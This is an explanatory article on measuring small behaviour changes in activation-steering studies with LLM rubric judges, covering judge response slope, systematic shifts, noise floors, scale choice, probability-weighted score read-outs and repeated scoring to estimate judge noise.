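# Can an LLM judge detect small changes in behaviour? Testing and calibrating rubric scores against noise

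## What a rubric judge measures and how it can miss a change

A rubric judge is a language model that scores a text against written criteria, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers use such judges to measure behaviour that has no answer key, such as how warm an answer is, how much it flatters the user, or how heavily it qualifies its claims. Differences below a certain size don't show up in a judge's scores. This matters most when an experiment finds a small effect or none, because researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether the behaviour stayed the same or the judge responded weakly to a change.

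Many of these experiments are steering studies. Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model generates an answer, the experimenter alters its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. In the simplest form, the experimenter adds one fixed vector at one layer, multiplied by a coefficient that sets the strength. To get the vector, the experimenter usually runs the model on pairs of inputs, one that brings out a trait and one that does not, and averages the differences between their activations.

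### How a steering study scores its answers

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 20 traits, including humour, hedging and a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge. For each trait, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors per layer, then averaged these into one steering vector. They added the vector at every generated token while the model answered 100 held-out questions, which had not been used to build it. The completions (the answers generated by the model under study) were greedy, meaning the model always took the most probable next token, so the same input should give the same answer.

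A judge, which was Google's Gemma 3 12B in most of the work, gave every completion two scores. The concept score ran from 0, when the trait was absent, to 100, when it was strongly present, and the judge's prompt included a short description of the trait. The coherence score ran from text that is not even valid English to an answer that shows a clear grasp of the question, whether or not the answer is correct. Strong steering often makes the text incoherent, and without the coherence score, gibberish with a high concept score would count as a success. Robertson and colleagues averaged the two scores, then averaged over the 100 questions to get one number for each combination of layer and coefficient.

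Their search tried 50 such combinations per trait in a single run. That makes 50 × 100 × 2 = 10,000 scores for one trait on one model, which is too many to hire people for. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a RAND paper on stress-testing judges, also say that model judges have spread because human ratings are good but expensive and hard to scale. Simple word counts cost even less than model judges, but they miss too much. For example, a program that counts "perhaps" and "might" will miss an answer that hedges by listing exceptions.

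### A one-point difference and four explanations

In a hypothetical steering study, a model answers 100 prompts without intervention, then answers the same prompts with a hedging vector added. A rubric judge scores each of the 200 completions separately for hedging, from 0 to 100, with no label showing whether the vector was on. For each prompt, the experimenter subtracts the unsteered score from the steered score. The average of the 100 differences is +1 point.

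On a scale of 100 that looks like nothing, and it is tempting to write that the vector has no effect on hedging. Four quite different situations could lie behind the number:

- The behaviour did not change. The vector altered the answers, perhaps their length or their examples, but left them as hedged as before.
- The intervention barely altered the text. The coefficient was too low or the layer was wrong, and most steered answers repeat the unsteered ones almost word for word.
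- The sample was too small. The vector has a real average effect, but the differences vary so much from prompt to prompt that 100 of them cannot separate it from zero.
- The judge cannot register a change of this size. A careful reader would find the steered answers more hedged, and the scores hardly moved.

An inert intervention is the easiest to check, because the experimenter can compare the two sets of answers directly. With greedy completions, any difference in wording comes from the vector, apart from differences caused by small numerical variation between runs. An inert intervention is a realistic possibility, because Robertson and colleagues found that some traits tolerate a wide range of settings while others have narrow peaks, where a slight change of layer or coefficient removes most of the effect. They argue that researchers who use one layer for every trait can mistake a bad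 setting for a bad vector.

If the 100 differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their mean would be 10 / √100 = 1 point, and a 95% interval around the observed mean of 1 point would run from about −1 to +3. That interval includes both zero and an effect almost three times the observed one. Showing that the effect is negligible would require an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

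Adding prompts does not help if the judge cannot detect the change, and the usual validation does not reveal this problem. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a typical check, in which two people compared pairs of texts that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored at least 50 points apart, with one below 20 and the other above 70. The paper reports how often they agreed with the judge. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can tell a strongly expressed trait from a nearly absent one, but not that it can detect a one-point difference like the one in the invented study.

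### Slope, shift and noise

A simple model separates the ways in which a score can go wrong:

judged change = λ × real change + b + noise

The real change is the average change in behaviour, expressed in the points that an agreed reference would assign, such as careful human raters or texts written to differ by known steps. The response slope λ is the number of points the judge's score moves for each point of real change. At λ = 1 the score follows the behaviour one for one, and at λ = 0 it does not respond. The term b is a systematic shift in the score that the intervention causes without changing the behaviour. For example, b is positive if the vector makes answers ramble and the judge scores rambling as hedging. Noise is everything that averages out with more prompts or repeated scoring, including judge noise, which is the variation in the score when the same judge scores the same text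 again.

A low λ can hide a real effect. If the real change is 5 points, λ = 0.2 and there is no shift (b = 0), the expected result is 0.2 × 5 + 0 = +1, so the invented study's +1 could come from a vector that works quite well. A shift can also create an apparent effect when nothing has changed. With the same λ and b = 1, the expected result is 0.2 × 0 + 1 = +1. A shift can even reverse the sign of an effect. If the real change is 4 points, λ = 0.5 and b = −3, the expected result is 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1. Scoring ten thousand prompts instead of a hundred would reduce the noise but would not change λ or b.

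*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a Spotify paper on when offline scores can replace live experiments, derives the model for judges that answer yes or no. If p is the share of answers that are really good, the judge passes good answers at its true-positive rate TP and wrongly passes bad ones at the rate 1 − TN, where TN is its true-negative rate. The judged pass rate is therefore TP × p + (1 − TN) × (1 − p), which rearranges to (TP + TN − 1) × p + (1 − TN). If the judge's error rates are the same for treated and untreated answers, subtracting the untreated pass rate from the treated one cancels the constant 1 − TN and leaves (TP + TN − 1) times the real change, so λ = TP + TN − 1. A judge with TP = 0.90 and TN = 0.95 has λ = 0.85, which means it shrinks every effect by 15% and never changes its sign.

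*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer as correct. The measured accuracy is 100% whatever the true accuracy is. The judge's TP is 1 and its TN is 0, so λ is 0, and the score stays the same whether the model improves or declines.

If the judge's error rates differ between treated and untreated answers, a shift b remains in the judged change. In Schultzberg's worked case, the treatment raises the share of good answers by 2.0 percentage points, to 65%, but the judge is three percentage points less likely to pass a good answer when it comes from the treated system. The judged change is 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points. A real improvement is measured as a slight decline, and more test questions only make the wrong figure more precise. Human labels on samples from both arms can estimate or bound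 the shift. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues more generally that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for judge error may fit one model and not the other. A model with a steering vector and the same model without it count as two models here.

An error that is the same in both arms cancels when one arm's scores are subtracted from the other's. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, three judges scored the same 88,000 responses and gave mean concept scores of 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. If the judges differed only by a constant, subtracting unsteered from steered scores would remove the whole disagreement. If they differed in slope, one judge would report a larger effect than another from the same texts. The means alone can't show which is the case. The correlations between the judges, which were all above 0.8 across steering settings,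 can't either, because multiplying all of one judge's scores by 0.2 would leave them unchanged. The correlations are good evidence about which settings steer more than others, which is what Robertson and colleagues wanted to know, but not about the size of λ.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a closely related model to the log-odds that each judge prefers one of two candidates. Each judge has its own slope, constant leaning and noise level, plus a term for how it reacts to a particular change to the input. The constant leaning cancels in a before-and-after comparison, and the reaction term corresponds to b.

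For scores from 0 to 100, the straight line is an approximation. The slope may vary along the scale. For example, a judge might easily separate 20 from 70 but give 40 and 45 the same score, particularly if it rounds to multiples of ten. An estimate of λ from large differences can therefore be far too high for a small change.

At least one steering study may show under-response. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) steered a reasoning model on 100 mathematics problems. They gave a judge, GPT-5-nano, the text before and after steering and had it rate from 1 to 100 how well the change matched the intended direction. The four features they tested scored 83, 58, 36 and 31. After reading the outputs, they concluded that the judge systematically underestimated the match, and they advise treating the scores as lower bounds. This is an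 impression from manual inspection, and it could reflect either scores that rise too little as the match improves (a low slope) or scores that are too low by a constant amount. A constant error would cancel if the judge scored each text separately and one score were subtracted from the other, but here the judge rates the change directly, so the error remains.

### Reliability, invariance, sensitivity and validity

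Papers on LLM judges use several terms for a good judge, and whether a judge can support a null result depends on which of them it satisfies. Suppose a judge scores the sentence "The bridge will hold" for hedging.

Reliability means that the judge gives the same score each time it scores the same sentence. Invariance means that the score stays the same when an edit leaves the hedging unchanged, as when "The bridge will hold" becomes "The bridge is going to hold". Sensitivity means that the score changes when the hedging changes, as when the sentence becomes "The bridge will probably hold". Validity means that the score measures hedging rather than something that tends to accompany it, and this requires both invariance and sensitivity.

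A judge that always answers 50 is perfectly reliable and perfectly invariant, but its λ is 0, so it cannot detect any change. A judge that counts words is also perfectly reliable, and it would pass a quick sensitivity test because its score rises when someone adds "probably" to "The bridge will hold". But its score rises just as much when someone adds "old", which expresses no uncertainty, and only a test of invariance would reveal this.

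Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge can have any combination of invariance and sensitivity. A judge that always gives the same verdict, for example, has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity. The researchers then measured both for seven judges on edits to scientific claims, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the correct verdict. At matched high invariance, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered and changed it on only 31.9% of those that should. The second figure does not translate directly into a λ of 0.3, because the researchers used a cut-off to turn graded scores into verdicts, and a score can move substantially without crossing it. Still, the gap is too wide to infer sensitivity from stability.

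A judge can also be reliable and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 on test-retest reliability but strongly favoured an answer for its position in the prompt. The share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. A judge that scores one text at a time can't have this bias, but it can make some other mistake just as consistently.

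"Reliability" also has an older meaning in educational test theory, where it is a coefficient computed from the spread of scores. This coefficient may hardly describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. One such coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu could move the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed. A low value may therefore mean only that the answers were similar, as they usually are in a study of small effects.

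Fine-grained scales are harder for judges to use. Dev and colleagues tested four judges with edits that should change a score and edits that should not, and the judges did worse on essays graded from 1 to 6 than on yes/no safety questions. The comparison is a little unfair because they counted only exact matches and used about ten samples per test. The judges' average error on the essays is more informative. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.48 of a grade, depending on the judge. One grade is a fifth of the scale, so a single text's score would be off by roughly 5 to 10 points out of 100. Averaging over many texts reduces the random part of this error but not the systematic part.

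The noise floor is the size of the score difference that appears when the behaviour of interest has not changed. Judge noise is one part of it, but even a judge that always gives the same answer the same score can have a high floor, because almost any intervention rewords the answers and rewording alone can move the score. Sham controls, such as a random vector the same size as the real one, measure the floor under the conditions of the real experiment.

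In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested judges that compare two answers by showing them the same answer twice and counting how often they preferred one copy. They call this preference dark current, after the signal that a light sensor gives in the dark. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a strict prompt never preferred either copy in 102 trials. But on 102 pairs with a real difference in quality, the model picked the answer that the benchmark labels as better only 58.8% of the time with the strict prompt, compared with 82.4% with a neutral prompt.

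An earlier, smaller experiment by Usami and colleagues with the same model shows that reducing a judge's false preferences can also make it miss real differences. They wrote answers that satisfied a known number of requirements. Under the ordinary prompt, the judge preferred one of two equally good answers in 25.8% of calls, and it picked the better answer 94% of the time when the two differed by a single requirement. The strict prompt eliminated the false preferences but cut correct choices to 50%, because the judge declared ties where it had previously picked the better answer.

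## Writing the rubric, choosing the scale and reading out the score

Usami and colleagues found that a prompt's wording can determine whether a judge detects a small difference. A rubric judge's response slope λ also depends on its criteria, its numerical scale and its read-out, the rule that turns the judge's output into a score.

### Writing criteria for one behaviour

Many judge prompts ask for one number that covers several qualities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) told their judges to consider an answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality, then give a single score. This suited their goal of predicting which of two answers people prefer, but it would suit a steering study badly. If a steering vector makes answers more careful and less detailed, the judge may add points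 for one change and deduct points for the other, so the score may not change.

A rubric for the invented hedging study could read: "Score how many of the answer's factual claims carry a qualification. 0: none. 25: a few. 50: about half. 75: most. 100: all. Ignore length, politeness and whether the claims are true." These five descriptions, each tied to a particular score, are called anchors. The rubric uses a share of claims because a plain count would rise whenever steering made the answers longer.

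This rubric will miss some changes even if the judge applies it perfectly. If the vector turns "this will probably work" into "this might conceivably work", the answer is more hedged, but the share of qualified claims is the same, so λ is 0 for that kind of change. The experimenter therefore has to decide before the study which changes count as more hedging, and read a sample of steered answers to see which kind the vector produces.

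A second criterion, for the strength of the qualifications, would catch the missing change. But adding criteria can also dilute an effect. Suppose the experimenter averages five criteria, each scored from 0 to 100, and steering raises one of them by 5 points and leaves the other four unchanged. The average rises by only 1 point. If the noise in the five scores is independent and equally large, averaging divides it by √5, or about 2.2. The effect shrinks more than the noise, so it is harder to detect in the average than in the criterion that moved. If steering raises all five criteria by 5 points, the average also rises by 5, with 2.2 times less noise than a single criterion. Splitting a rubric therefore helps when the parts move together, though the gain will usually be less than 2.2 times because one judge reading one text tends to make related errors on all five criteria. An experimenter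 who wants to test the criteria separately should name the main one in advance, since testing five criteria creates more opportunities for a false positive.

A judge may give an overall verdict that has little to do with the criteria in its prompt. To check, the experimenter can ask for a score on each criterion as well as an overall score, then fit the overall score as a weighted sum of the criterion scores across a few hundred answers. R², the share of the variance in the overall score that the weighted sum reproduces, estimates how much of the verdict the rubric explains. An R² of 0.4 would leave 60% of the variance to other sources, such as noise, a way of combining the criteria that a weighted sum can't capture, or a quality the rubric doesn't mention. A high R² doesn't prove that the judge based its verdict on the criteria, because a judge that gives every score from one general impression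 will also have an R² near 1. In that case the criterion scores will be almost perfectly correlated with each other, even for criteria that ought to vary separately.

Judges agree with each other much better on some criteria than on others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when all raters give each item the same score and falls if they order the items differently or if one rater is consistently more generous. When scoring from 0 to 5, the models reached an ICC of 0.969 on how similar two sentences were in meaning, but only 0.573 on summaries. The students reached 0.978 and 0.930. The students had some advantage on both tasks because there were more of them, and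 averages over more raters are steadier. The summaries evidently differed in ways that people could agree on, and the models applied less consistent standards to them.

### The same answers on thirteen scales

Judges use far fewer than the 101 whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score answers from 1 to 99, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036, and each number next to a multiple of 5 only 0.002. That range has 19 multiples of 5, so about 68% of the probability (19 × 0.036) fell on about a fifth of the numbers.

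Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested whether the choice of scale changes the verdict itself. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks, and the same model then judged its own answers for correctness, completeness and quality. The texts, the criteria and the judge stayed the same, and only the two numbers that marked the ends of the scale changed. The thirteen scales included familiar ones, such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and deliberately awkward ones, such as 0.74–1.48 and −3.7–8.9. To compare them, the researchers converted every score to its position between the ends:

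normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the choice of scale had no effect, an answer would get the same normalised score on all thirteen scales. Instead, 14.2% of the scores on the other twelve scales differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 normalised points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Kim and colleagues did not score the answers a second time on the same scale, so we can't tell how much of the 14.2% ordinary rescoring would have produced. Rounding on the 0–5 scale can't by itself produce a difference of more than 10 points, because whole numbers from 0 to 5 convert to multiples of 20, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 20 changes a score by at most 10.

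The researchers added two more benchmarks and compared tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing, with tasks that have a checkable answer, such as mathematics. Differences exceeded 10 points in 19.9% of cases for the first group and 11.8% for the second. Hedging, warmth and flattery belong in the first group. The division is rough, because Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, counts as judgement-heavy but had a rate of only 9.9%, below three of the four checkable benchmarks. GPT-5-mini gave its own Arena-Hard answers an average of 97.4 out of 100 on the 0–5 scale, and scores that close to the maximum have little room to differ.

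A narrow scale can distort scores when a number that the judge often uses lies some way below the top. Some scales with odd upper ends did much worse than the rest for this reason. In a further experiment with 0–100 as the reference, 59.2% of scores on a 3.7–4.7 scale and 81.5% on a 6.2–7.2 scale differed from the reference by more than 10 points after conversion. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the judge gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0. It seems to have used 7.0 for "excellent", but 7.0 converts to 100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / 1.0 = 80. On a 1.3–2.04 scale, only 12.1% of scores differed by more than 10 points, compared with 14.2% to 16.0% on three slightly wider scales with whole-number ends, because the judge's scores clustered at 2.04 and 2.00, which convert to 100 and about 95.

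No steering study is likely to use a 6.2–7.2 scale, and a bias that is equal in both arms cancels. It matters more whether the scale alters a difference between two sets of texts. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge eight models on six of the scales, and their results allow a check. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 12B came out close together on Arena-Hard:

| Scale | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma 3 12B | Difference |
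|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 2.0 |
| 0 to 10 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 71.4 | 68.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 1.7 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 73.1 | 68.7 | 4.4 |

GPT-4o-mini is ahead on every scale, and the order of all eight models never changed, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to know which of two systems scores higher. The size of the difference is much less stable, ranging from 1.3 to 4.4 points for the same 500 pairs of answers. Some of this spread may be rescoring noise. Still, a steering study that reports "+2 points" should state the scale and should not compare the figure with an effect measured on a different scale.

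The same paper has evidence on whether judges that agree on the order of answers also have the same slope, which the steering results of Robertson and colleagues left open. On science and mathematics questions with known answers, GPT-4o-mini scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 89.8% of the time (counting ties as half), and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B did so 91.6% of the time. The judges were almost equally good by this measure, but on the 0–5 scale the average gap between correct and incorrect answers was 44.7 normalised points for GPT-4o-mini and 79.4 for GPT-OSS-20B. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one is the same real change for both judges, so GPT-OSS-20B's slope is 79.4 / 44.7 = 1.8 times as steep.

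### Which scale agrees best with people

Li and colleagues compared three scales by how closely the average score of their six models matched the average score of their twelve students. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small and inconsistent to justify dropping 0–100. The best scale was 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905 on 0–5) and 0–10 for open-ended chat answers (0.570 against 0.517). The researchers also ran Gemini and Llama at four settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The 0–5 scale usually came first, but 0–100 matched or beat it in a few runs.

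The experiment also does not show that fewer levels are better, because Li and colleagues did not limit the number of levels on any scale. They varied the range of the numbers but allowed fractions throughout, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100.

Neither study measured how a judge responds to a small change. Kim and colleagues scored the same texts repeatedly, which can reveal shifts between scales, but they did not edit any text to change its quality by a known amount. Li and colleagues measured agreement across items that differed widely, and an agreement coefficient across such items barely changes when fine detail is lost. For example, if the true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a judge that rounds them all to the nearest ten adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 / √12 ≈ 2.9 points, but its ICC with the true scores would still be above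 0.99. A judge that always scores 15 points too high would have a lower ICC, about 0.89, even though its λ would be 1.

In a steering study, using one scale throughout and checking how the judge's scores are spread across it matter more than whether the scale is 0–5 or 0–100.

### Three ways to read out a score

Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an invented example, it assigns a 60% probability to a score of 70 and 40% to a score of 80 for an unsteered answer. For the steered answer to the same prompt, the probabilities are 52% and 48%. The experimenter can turn these probabilities into a score in three ways.

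The usual way is to sample, which means the software draws one of the two numbers at random according to their probabilities. The unsteered answer then gets 70 in 60% of runs and 80 in the other 40%. A second way is to take the most likely score, as greedy decoding does. The third is to multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results. This probability-weighted mean is 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 80 = 74.0 for the unsteered answer and 0.52 × 70 + 0.48 × 80 = 74.8 for the steered one.

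| Read-out | Unsteered | Steered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled score | 70 or 80 | 70 or 80 | −10, 0 or +10 |
| Most likely score | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 74.0 | 74.8 | +0.8 |

The most likely score doesn't change at all, though it would jump by 10 points if the vector were slightly stronger and the judge put 51% on 80. A sampled score does respond to the shift in probabilities, but a single pair of draws is almost no evidence of it, since +10 is only a little more common than −10 (29% of pairs against 21%). Only the weighted mean shows the 0.8-point difference from one reading of each text.

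The weighted mean measures the judge's scoring more finely, but it can't correct the judge's errors. If the judge put the extra 8% on the score 80 because the answer was longer, not because it was more hedged, the mean would change by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues compared the most likely score with the mean on pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and accuracy was the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Across four judges, several kinds of prompt and two benchmarks, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. For GPT-4o on the benchmark RewardBench, accuracy was 84.0% with the most likely score and 88.0% with the mean. Nearly all of that gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the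 better answer in 72% of those. Counting 0.72 instead of 0.5 for each tied pair adds 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy. So even when two answers have the same most likely score, the judge's probabilities often contain information about which is better.

### Nine levels against ninety-nine

A finer scale did not improve accuracy on this benchmark, whether the judge's score was taken as the most likely score or the mean. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with scores from 1 to 99, eleven times as many levels as before. For GPT-4o, the most likely score produced more ties (20% instead of 17%), and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The mean's accuracy also fell, from 88.0% to 86.7%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, ties with the most likely score fell from 35% to 24%, but accuracy hardly changed (72.2% and 72.0%), and the mean's accuracy stayed at 79.3%. The extra levels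 did help a third method, which calculates the mean and then rounds it to a whole number. For GPT-4o, this method's ties fell from 16% to 3% and its accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%.

These figures are for judges that gave a score straight away. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation first, its most likely score did slightly better on 99 levels than on nine (86.1% against 85.1%). Writing an explanation also concentrates the judge's probabilities on fewer scores. On the nine-level scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a single answer fell from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%, which brings the mean closer to the most likely score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning, so its probabilities no longer show the uncertainty they otherwise would. The final probabilities therefore depend on which explanation the judge wrote, and the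 experimenter has to average over several explanations to recover the judge's overall mean. All four judges in these tests date from 2024, so the numbers may not carry over to newer models.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) found a similar trade-off on coarser scales. Twelve judges were given pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one, and scored each answer separately, first from 1 to 5 and then from 1 to 10. Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs on the shorter scale and 61.2% on the longer one. Ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. With all twelve judges, the longer scale produced fewer ties but put more pairs in the wrong order.

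The probability-weighted mean helps some models and harms others. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, it raised the average accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on pairs from 74% to 80%, compared with an ordinary score from 1 to 10, but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 74% to 64%. It failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, which did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number. When the researchers compared scores with reference ratings of single answers, the mean hardly helped even the good judges. Phi-4's correlation with the ratings was 0.59 with either method. Those answers varied widely in quality, and a coarse score is enough to rank very different answers.

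Before using the weighted mean, an experimenter can run two simple checks on a few dozen texts. First, the probabilities of the valid scores should add up to nearly 1. A judge like Prometheus would fail this check, because most of its probability falls on words instead of numbers. Second, the weighted mean for each text should match the average of many sampled scores. This check catches mistakes in extracting the probabilities. One common mistake occurs when a model writes numbers one digit at a time. The probability of 74 is then the probability of "7" multiplied by the probability of "4" after it, and software that looks only at the first token will confuse 7 with 70.

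### When the judge does not show its probabilities

Some commercial models return no token probabilities, and others return only part of the list. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens. On the scale from 1 to 99, those tokens held only 88% of the probability on RewardBench when the judge scored without an explanation. If the missing 12% belonged to scores 20 points higher on average, leaving them out would lower the mean by 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points. Much of that error would cancel when steered and unsteered answers are compared, but an experimenter looking for a one-point effect can't rely on that. On a scale with nine or ten levels, the list of 20 tokens has room for every score.

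If no probabilities are available, the experimenter can sample several scores for each text and average them. In the example above, the difference between one sampled score for the steered answer and one for the unsteered answer has a standard deviation of 7.0 points. For a single pair, the experimenter would need about 300 samples of each answer to reduce the standard error to 0.4 points, half the size of the effect. A study that averages over many pairs needs far fewer per answer. With 100 pairs like this one, sampling alone gives a standard error of 7.0 / √100 = 0.7 points with one sample per answer, and 0.22 with ten. Variation between prompts adds further error, which taking more samples per answer does not reduce.

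The sampling temperature also affects the average score. At a temperature of 0, the judge always gives its most likely score, so repeating the request returns 70 every time and averaging achieves nothing. At a temperature of 1, the average approaches the weighted mean. Temperatures in between distort the probabilities. At 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%, and 52% and 48% into 54% and 46%. The two means become 73.1 and 74.6, and the difference between them grows from 0.8 to 1.5 points, although neither the texts nor the judge has changed. When the judge is nearly certain about a text, lowering the temperature shrinks the difference instead. The experimenter should therefore use the same temperature for the whole study and report it.

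### When rounding averages out, and when it doesn't

There is a good argument that rounding has little effect on the average score. Suppose a judge rounds an underlying score for each text to the nearest ten, and steering raises every underlying score by 1 point. Most reported scores do not change. But if the underlying scores are spread evenly, one text in ten lies within a point of the next rounding boundary. Those texts gain 10 points each, so the average reported score rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. In general, for any step size w and smaller shift d, a fraction d/w of the texts moves by w, so the average moves by d.

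Rounding adds some noise, but not much. Across 100 pairs of answers, a one-point shift would be expected to appear as 10 differences of +10 and 90 of zero. These have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard error of their mean is 0.3, and a study could detect the shift if nothing else varied. Kim and colleagues found that eight models kept their order on six very different scales, which is consistent with this argument because they averaged 500 answers per model on each benchmark.

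The argument depends on the texts being spread across the rounding steps. In a steering study they may not be, because all the unsteered answers come from one model and often resemble each other. If the judge's impressions all lie between 71 and 73, a shift of 1 point takes none of them to 75, so the average score does not move and the response slope is 0. If the same judge's impressions all lie between 74 and 75, the same shift takes all of them to 75 or above, so the average rises by 10 and the slope is 10.

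Very wide steps make small changes hard to detect even when the impressions are evenly spread. Some judges use only a handful of values, which is known as scale collapse. If a judge gives every answer either 35 or 75, a 1-point shift in its impressions changes the scores of only 1 in 40 texts, by 40 points each. The expected change in the average is still 1 point, but its standard error with 100 pairs is 0.62. A 1-point change would be hard to distinguish from the rounding noise alone, even before counting other sources of variation.

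Scores that pile up at the end of the scale are a more serious problem, because they can't move any further in that direction. Scores often pile up at the top when judges rate quality. Girrbach and colleagues found that strong judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, gave averages between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to answers that GPT-4 had rejected. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 78.9% of the scores on the 0–5 scale were 5. If an intervention improved all of those answers equally, only the remaining 21.1% could gain any points, so the average would rise by at most about a fifth of the real improvement. Scoring more texts would not help, and neither would a finer scale if the judge still gave its top score to the same answers.

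Real-valued scores, such as the weighted mean, can help because they use the extra information in the judge's probabilities. If a judge puts 97% on the top score for one answer and 90% on it for another, the probabilities distinguish the two answers, although the ordinary read-out gives both a 5. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that real-valued scores solve the problem of bunching because researchers can stretch and shift them freely. Stretching makes the numbers look better spread, but it multiplies the noise by the same factor as the effect, so it doesn't make an undetectable change detectable.

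Anchors affect how many answers receive the maximum score. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the maximum to a perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one and values in between to partly correct ones. On the awkward 6.2–7.2 scale, this reduced the share of mathematics answers whose normalised score was more than 10 points away from the 0–5 reference from 64.8% to 3.2%. A plain list of the permitted scores reduced it only to 25.4%. On Arena-Hard, where no answer key defines a perfect answer, the instruction about the maximum reduced the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%. With that instruction, 95.4% of the mathematics scores were the maximum, which is appropriate for problems that the model nearly always solves. However, an experimenter who wants to see a trait increase needs an anchor at 100 that describes something more extreme than any answer the study is likely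 to produce.

The experimenter can find most of these problems before steering by looking at the scores of the unsteered answers. In a hypothetical pilot for the hedging study, 62 of 100 unsteered answers score 0, 25 score 10 and 13 score 20. A vector meant to reduce hedging could lower the average by at most (25 × 10 + 13 × 20) / 100 = 5.1 points, even if it removed every qualification. If it removed a fifth of the hedging, the average would fall by only about 1 point. The experimenter could instead choose prompts on which the unsteered model hedges more, such as medical questions or forecasts. The score would then have more room to fall, but the finding would be narrower, because a vector that makes forecasts blunter may not change answers that were already blunt.

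## Measuring how much the scores vary when nothing has changed

The pilot's unsteered answers can also show how much scores vary when the behaviour stays the same, but only if the experimenter scores each answer more than once. If two answers score 40 and 52, the second may be more hedged, or the judge may have happened to score it high on that call. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how finely judged benchmarks can separate systems, Anand (2026) uses a statistical model to show that one call per answer isn't enough to separate the judge's random error from its lasting reaction to that particular answer. Anand therefore ran every judgment three times. Anand also audited 628 papers and found that at most a fifth stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

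### Changing one thing at a time

Three steps, all using the unsteered model, measure different sources of variation:

| Step | What stays the same | What the spread of scores contains |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer again | Answer and judge prompt | Judge noise |
| Generate new answers to the same prompts | Prompts and judge prompt | Generation noise and judge noise |
| Reword the judge prompt | Answers and criteria | Effects of wording and judge noise |

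Two scores per answer are enough to estimate judge noise if there are many answers. Half the average squared difference between an answer's two scores gives the variance of a single score due to judge noise. If the average squared difference over 100 answers in the hedging study is 72, the variance is 36 and the standard deviation is 6 points. If the noise is roughly normal, this estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, or 0.4 points.

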